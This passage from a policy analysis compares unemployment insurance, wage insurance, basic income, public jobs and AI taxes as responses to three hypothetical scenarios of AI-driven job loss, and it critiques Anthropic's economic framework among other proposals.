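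Ron Wyden's package would also end data centers' bonus depreciation, research credits and tax break for investing in poor areas. It would add an excise tax on data center operators, according to the Senate Finance Committee, which gave no rate when it announced the draft. The tax could bring in money for as long as the centers run, so it would be a steadier source than Warner's. Wyden's plan is also better suited to sudden job loss, because the tax would fund worker assistance and his companion draft expands UI, which pays everyone who qualifies.

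Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September, would create an AI Horizon Fund. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), supporters describe a "Big Tech tax" that would pay for training, apprenticeships, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits, and one praises the bill for protecting workers before the disruption starts. Whether the money would arrive that early depends on the kind of tax. A sales tax would bring in revenue at once, while a profits tax could raise little in years when AI companies spend more than they earn.

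### Objections to taxing AI

A tax on data centers doesn't fall directly on the companies that lay people off. An insurer that replaces 500 clerks with software would pay only whatever part of the tax its supplier passed on. Data centers also serve hospitals, researchers and people whose jobs are safe. If the tax is high enough to matter, companies can run the same software from centers in other countries, and the clerks still lose their jobs. Economists also generally advise against taxing the equipment that businesses use to produce things, because such taxes make the economy less productive.

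These objections apply more to a new excise tax than to ending a tax break. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the effective tax rate was 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor and only about 5 percent on equipment and software. A company deciding between a clerk and a program therefore has a tax reason to choose the program. Removing bonus depreciation for data centers would narrow that gap but leave the break in place for other kinds of automation.

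The federal government may not need to collect the money in advance. It can borrow within days, as it did in 2020, so fast payment depends more on having a law that already sets out who gets paid than on having a full fund. A dedicated tax is more useful politically, because it gives Congress less reason to cut benefits when they become expensive. Even that protection isn't guaranteed, since the trust fund Congress planned for Trade Adjustment Assistance never came into use.

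### Federal or union administration

*A Plan to Reform the Unemployment Insurance System in the United States* (Dube 2021) proposes replacing the state programs with a single federal one. The government would need one computer system instead of 53, and staff in regions with few layoffs could process claims from a state with many. That would be a large advantage if AI job losses were concentrated in a few states. But one failure would stop payments everywhere, and the move would take years. The Internal Revenue Service paid stimulus checks quickly in 2020 partly because it didn't have to ask anyone why a job ended. Sharing software is a smaller step, and the Labor Department has published the code for New Jersey's application so that any state can use it.

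Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting labor unions and similar worker organizations run their own funds alongside the state ones. People who lost a job could choose a certified union fund, which would pay their benefits and help them retrain or find work. Employers and workers would contribute through payroll taxes, and the federal government would add subsidies. The state would transfer enough to cover each person's benefits. In a poll by the group that published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

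Unions already run most unemployment funds in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, an arrangement called the Ghent system. These countries have some of the highest rates of union membership in the world, and the funds seem to be one reason. *Erosion of the Ghent System and Union Membership Decline* (Böckerman and Uusitalo, 2006) attributes a fall of more than ten percentage points in the share of Finnish workers in unions mainly to an independent fund that began to offer insurance without union membership.

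The Nordic evidence is less reassuring about coverage because joining a fund is voluntary. When Sweden sharply raised the fees in 2007, several hundred thousand people left, shortly before the 2008 recession. Hertel-Fernandez's plan largely avoids this danger because workers could still turn to the state program. The studies of membership don't examine whether unions pay claims faster than governments, which would be more relevant to a surge. A union fund would also need trained staff before the claims arrived.

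The American evidence is better for having outside groups help people apply. Maine used some of the 2021 money to pay community organizations to guide laid-off workers through UI. A study by Evermore, Hertel-Fernandez and David Madland found that people who got this help were about twice as likely to receive their first payment within three weeks. Those who sought help may have been more organized to begin with, and two of the researchers advocate changes to UI. But the program is cheap, and unions could offer the same service now without taking over the payments.

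## How each kind of support would perform in three patterns of AI job loss

Even a state with a healthy trust fund and plenty of trained staff can't pay someone its rules exclude. Who gets help depends on how AI reduces employment and differs greatly across three hypothetical cases.

In case A, employers lay off few people but stop hiring beginners. Suppose 300,000 people who finish college in 2027 don't find the office jobs they would normally have found. Even if all of them keep looking for work, they raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

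In case B, employers lay off 1.5 million office workers over a year. Competition from China eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to estimates that Dynan and colleagues cite. Case B is a loss of similar size in one year instead of seven.

Case C takes the most severe of the four scenarios in the same paper and shortens it from 30 years to five. Unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, and labor force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, falls by 4 points. Dynan and colleagues describe the result as 6 percent fewer workers, which is about 10 million people. The number is probably higher, because the participation rate is a share of all adults. Four percent of 276 million adults is 11 million people, and nearly 3 million more would be unemployed, so about 14 million fewer people would be working.

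The table shows what each kind of support would do. Wage insurance, cause-tested aid and universal payments would all need a new law, and the table's dates for these three are counted from the day each is in place.

| Support | A: hiring of beginners stops | B: 1.5 million layoffs in a year | C: 14 million fewer workers in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular UI | Almost nobody | Most people laid off, from about week four, usually until week 26 | The same, but only while they search |
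| Extended UI | Nobody | Nobody in most states | Nobody in most states |
| Cause-tested aid | Nobody | Approved groups, months after the layoff, while they train | The same, with a longer backlog |
| Means-tested aid | Graduates with little money, within about 30 days; food aid often stops after three months | Mostly people whose UI and savings have run out | The same, for many more people |
| Wage insurance | Nobody | People in lower-paid new jobs, from the first weeks of work, for up to two years | The same, but fewer people find jobs |
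| Short-time work | Nobody | Staff whose employers cut hours instead of jobs, until the plan ends | Few, because the work doesn't return |
| Universal payments | Everyone, from two weeks to several months after a law passes | The same | The same |

### When employers stop hiring beginners

Regular UI, extended UI, cause-tested aid and wage insurance all depend on an earlier job, which new graduates usually haven't had. Short-time work could even hurt them, since a company that has cut its whole staff's hours has little reason to hire.

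Means-tested aid is the only existing support likely to reach her. If she lives alone with no income and few savings, she can get about $300 a month for food, normally within 30 days of applying. This aid lasts only three months unless she meets the work rules. If she is under 22 and lives with her parents, the agency counts their income too. If a parent has a health plan, she can stay on it until she is 26.

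The $250-a-week jobseeker allowance in the 2025 Senate bill would fill most of this gap. It would cost about $2 billion if all 300,000 graduates collected it for 26 weeks. It would do less to limit the lasting damage to their careers. Equitable Growth cites research finding that people who can't get into the labor market earn less and advance more slowly than peers who started in better times.

Part of the reason is that junior jobs also provide training. An accounting firm pays a beginner to check invoices, and the work teaches her to be an accountant. If software checks the invoices, the firm has to pay for her training without getting much work in return, and she may take her skills to a competitor. Dynan and colleagues suggest the government might subsidize employers to train juniors together. That could do more for the graduate than an allowance, though it would take longer to arrange.

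Economists disagree about whether case A has already begun. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude, says in its economic policy framework that employment of entry-level workers has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Argument points out that the declines in two such studies started immediately after ChatGPT's release in 2022, before companies had worked out how to use it. High interest rates or earlier overhiring could have caused a drop with that timing.

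### 1.5 million office layoffs in a year

UI does the most good in case B. If all 1.5 million people claimed, they would add about 29,000 new claims a week to the current 194,000. Most agencies could probably handle that, unless the layoffs came mainly in a few states.

Suppose a single 35-year-old clerk without children loses her job on January 4, 2027, in a state that pays her $450 a week for 26 weeks and applies the federal food aid limits. Her support would look like this:

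| Period | What she gets |
|---|---|
| January | Nothing until UI starts, probably late in the month |
| February to early July | About $1,950 a month in UI, which is too much for food aid |
| July to September | About $300 a month in food aid, if her savings are below $3,000 |
| From October | No cash or food aid, unless she works or trains enough to keep the food aid |

Workers wouldn't get extra weeks of UI in July, because layoffs spread over a year don't raise national unemployment enough to meet the triggers in current law or in the 2025 bill. A revived Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) would get about 11,000 petitions, so investigators would fall behind unless the Labor Department hired many more of them.

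Wage insurance would go to people who had found new jobs at lower pay. Together, UI and wage insurance would then mainly leave out the 600,000 people still looking for work after six months, many of them clerks. Manning and Aguirre (2026), as summarized by Dynan and colleagues, found that workers in jobs exposed to AI are on average better placed than others to change occupation, but that millions of them would struggle to do so, many in clerical and administrative jobs.

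### 14 million fewer workers in five years

Unemployment in case C rises by 0.4 points a year. That is too slow to meet the 0.5-point test in the 2025 bill, and the national rate wouldn't reach the bill's other threshold, 5.5 percent, for nearly four years. Under current law, a state with average unemployment would never qualify for extra weeks, because the rate stops rising at 6 percent and the lowest threshold based on the total unemployment rate is 6.5 percent. Employment would meanwhile fall by more than 8 percent.

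The unemployment rate misses most of the job loss because it doesn't count people who stop looking for work. They also lose eligibility for UI, which pays only people who are searching. Some older workers could claim disability insurance or reduced Social Security retirement benefits, which start at age 62. A 45-year-old in good health could claim neither, and long gaps in her earnings record would reduce her Social Security benefits when she retired.

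Food aid doesn't adapt well to this case either. Unemployment in most states would stay well below 10 percent, the rate at which a state can suspend the three-month limit on food aid, so most states would have to enforce the limit while millions of jobs disappeared. Medicaid would reach more people, but they would have to meet its new work requirement.

Whether the government could afford more support depends on how much AI also adds to the economy. Dynan and colleagues added each of their scenarios to the Congressional Budget Office's projections, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

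| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt after 30 years, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | −39 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | −49 |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | −49 |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49 |

Debt is lower in every scenario because tax revenue grows with the economy while much federal spending doesn't. AI adds twice as much to productivity growth in the fourth scenario as in the second, but debt doesn't fall any further. This is because all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the economists assume it is taxed at about 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for the average income of the richest fifth. If workers in that fifth shared the gains, debt would be 94 points lower.

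These projections leave out the cost of any new help for people who lose work. They are also less reassuring for case C than for the original scenario. GDP is about 9 percent higher after a decade in scenario 4. If growth kept that pace but the job losses took only five years, the government would need most of the money before most of the revenue arrived. It could borrow the difference, but it would start with a large debt.

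### How soon public jobs, a basic income or shared ownership could begin

In case C, extra weeks of UI would only postpone the problem, because there wouldn't be enough jobs when they ran out. Dynan and colleagues consider several larger responses, some of which could start much sooner than others.

The government created public jobs quickly in 1933. The Civil Works Administration started that November and had about four million people on its payroll by January. Most of them did construction and repair work, which now depends much more on skilled labor and machines. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit a modern program better, since some of it requires few specific skills and many families can't afford it. But an agency can't safely send someone into a frail person's home without background checks and some training, so the first jobs would probably take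 months and a program for millions would take years. At $15 an hour, full-time wages for a million people would cost about $31 billion a year.

A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum without conditions. The IRS could do much of the work with the records it used for the stimulus checks, which started going out 15 days after the 2020 law passed. Monthly payments take longer to set up. Congress approved monthly child tax credit payments in March 2021, and families got the first one in July.

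Passing the law would probably be the slowest step, because of the cost. Dynan and colleagues estimate that $15,000 a year for each person would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Paying it only to the 14 million people in case C would cost $210 billion. But the government would then have to distinguish a displaced bookkeeper who has given up looking for work from someone who chose to retire early, and it has no record that shows the difference. Paying everyone a smaller amount, such as $1,000 a year, would avoid this problem and cost about $340 billion, but it wouldn't cover one month's rent in many cities.

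Shared ownership would be the slowest kind of support to provide a useful income. The government could buy company shares within months of a law passing, either for a public fund or for individual accounts. But at a 4 percent return, paying every adult $100 a month would take about $30,000 of shares each, or $8.3 trillion in total. Anthropic proposes accounts for everyone but concedes that they do "not cushion near-term displacement", since they need years to grow. Dynan and colleagues raise another reason to start early. If a few people come to own most of the gains from AI, they may also gain the political power to block sharing them.

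Public opinion doesn't clearly favor either jobs or cash. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job if machines did almost all paid work, 31 percent preferred a universal payment, and 24 percent weren't sure.

### How much the payments support spending

Economists measure how well a program supports the economy by its fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar the government spends. Estimates for UI range from about 0.7 to 1.9.

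The low figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects of Pandemic-Related Legislation on Output*, which projected in 2020 that each dollar of expanded unemployment benefits would raise GDP by 67 cents over about three years. It projected 60 cents per dollar for stimulus checks and 36 cents for the Paycheck Protection Program. The office expected social distancing to lower all three figures, because people couldn't spend the money in restaurants or on travel.

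The high figures come from comparisons between counties. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *The Importance of Unemployment Insurance as an Automatic Stabilizer*, used local differences in benefit generosity and estimated a multiplier of about 1.9. Hellwig (2021), in *Supply and Demand Effects of Unemployment Insurance Benefit Extensions*, studied benefit extensions and estimated 1.92. These comparisons show what happens when one county gets more money than another, but they leave out effects on the whole country, such as higher interest rates or the taxes that eventually pay for the benefits.

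In case B, if everyone claimed and about 14 percent of those still jobless found work each month, regular UI would pay out about $12 billion. By these estimates, the payments would add $8 billion to $23 billion to GDP. People would not have to stay home as they did in 2020, so the true figure is probably above the bottom of that range. Even the top of the range is tiny in an economy of more than $30 trillion, but the added spending could matter in a city that has lost several large offices.

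Benefits soften a local slump more than they prevent it. Di Maggio and Kermani found that raising generosity by one standard deviation reduced the effect of a bad shock on job growth by 7 percent and on earnings growth by 6 percent. UI supports spending only where it pays people, so it would do almost nothing in case A, and in case C its effect would fade as people used up their benefits. That would be a bad time to lose it, since shifting income toward rich households, which save more, could leave too little demand for what the economy can produce, as Dynan and colleagues warn.

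### Longer benefits and the search for work

Extending benefits also leads some people to take longer to find a job. Marinescu and Skandalis (2021), cited by Dynan and colleagues, showed that people search harder and become willing to accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. An extension delays this change, which can lead to a better job but also to a longer gap on a résumé.

American studies surveyed in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) suggest that making benefits available for 10 percent longer lengthens recipients' unemployment by about 3.3 to 4.9 percent. If the effect grew in proportion, extending benefits by 50 percent, from 26 to 39 weeks, would lengthen a 15-week spell of unemployment to about 17.5 to 19 weeks.

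Those studies follow individual workers. Acosta and colleagues estimated the effect on whole states. States choose whether to adopt the optional triggers in Extended Benefits, so two states with similar unemployment could offer different numbers of weeks. The economists compared such states using the rules and original unemployment figures back to 1976. They found that 13 extra weeks raised the unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points where people could get less than 60 weeks, but had almost no effect where people could already get 60 or more.

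Anthropic supports longer benefits partly because extensions did little to discourage job search in the Great Recession and the pandemic. But in the Great Recession many states already offered 81 to 99 weeks, and few people stay on benefits long enough for additional weeks to affect them. In case B most states would start from 26 weeks, so an extension could affect more people. Acosta and colleagues also found larger, though less certain, effects when they included the pandemic.

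If the 0.28-point estimate held nationally, giving everyone 13 more weeks of benefits would raise the number of unemployed people in case B by about 480,000, almost as many as the 600,000 the extension is meant to help. This is a serious objection to a general extension, though the figure probably overstates the harm. Claimants have to keep searching for work, so some of the increase could be people who would otherwise have stopped looking. The estimate also can't account for how the Federal Reserve would respond to a national extension.

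Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018) showed, as Dynan and colleagues note, that the best replacement rate is higher when jobs are scarce, because one clerk's slower search then mostly leaves an opening for another clerk. In case C jobs are scarce everywhere, so this argument is strongest there. In case B clerical jobs are scarce but hospitals may still need staff, so a clerk who waits for another clerical job has more to lose. Dynan and colleagues mention that one way to limit the harm is to give extra weeks of benefits only to people who use them to prepare for different work. That would make more sense in case B than in case C, where the training might not lead to a job.

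### Which support to build first

The Argument would strengthen ordinary UI before trying anything new. UI already exists in every state, doesn't depend on predicting which jobs AI will replace, and would be useful in other recessions. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* calls stronger social insurance one of the most effective ways to ease the transition. Horwitz and Moller would go further and have the federal government set a basic benefit nationwide, with longer payments when layoffs surge. Stronger UI suits case B well. It would help in case A only if Congress also covered people without a work record, and in case C the benefits would run out.

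Equitable Growth supports the same repairs but argues that they would fall short if AI changed the kinds of work available. UI can't train a clerk for a new occupation. The think tank suggests restoring the closer link that UI once had with the Employment Service, a New Deal program that matched workers with jobs. Equitable Growth and The Argument both want a better UI system however AI affects jobs, and they disagree mostly about how much else to build now.

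Others think more aid would make things worse. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, a Wall Street Journal commentary, Solon and former Republican senator Gramm argue that earlier programs did little for people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. They think new technology makes a country richer by freeing workers and money for more valuable uses, so the faster people move to new jobs, the larger the gain.

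Some evidence supports the view that aid slows the return to work, including the 2012 evaluation of TAA and the estimates for short benefits from Acosta and colleagues. But TAA's wage insurance got older workers back into jobs sooner, and workers who got little aid haven't moved smoothly into new jobs. Only a small share of the workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports got retraining. Dynan and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Autor and colleagues that employment in the affected places generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people took the jobs. A decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. These cases don't prove that more aid would have succeeded, but they are evidence against the idea that workers move easily to more productive work if the government stays out of the way.

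Anthropic would match the response to the severity of the disruption, using the unemployment rate as the main guide.

| Unemployment | Main forms of support in the framework |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer UI, aid for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up UI or can't find a first job |
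| Above past peaks | Still longer UI that moves toward a flat payment for everyone on it, with basic income and public wealth funds as possibilities |

The framework sensibly makes the payment flat, because benefits based on old wages are reasonable for a few months but hard to justify when someone has been out of work for years. Anthropic also wants better computer systems for unemployment insurance and faster labor statistics, whatever the unemployment rate.

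The weakness is using the unemployment rate as the guide. Unemployment would be about 4.2 percent in case A, no more than about 4.4 percent in case B, and 6 percent in case C, all well below 10 percent. The graduates in case A would need the payment for people who can't find a first job, but they wouldn't get it until there was a deep recession. Anthropic says governments should also watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

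Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells AI that employers could use to replace staff. Its framework mentions taxes on AI use only as a possibility at the highest level of disruption, whereas Senator Wyden would tax data centers now. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) says large technology companies have become "much more eager to be associated with solutions". But some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money or limit its freedom. It says it would support rules to slow displacement at around 10 percent unemployment if they applied to every company. It also wants AI developers to report how their products affect jobs.

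Dynan and colleagues suggest starting some programs on a small scale now, so that the government can expand them quickly, or passing triggers that would start them later. For example, they would have the government start buying shares if capital's part of national income rose above a set level. A trigger for case C could use the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. This measure includes people who have stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out, and retirements would hardly affect it. But it would miss most of the graduates in case A, because they are under 25.
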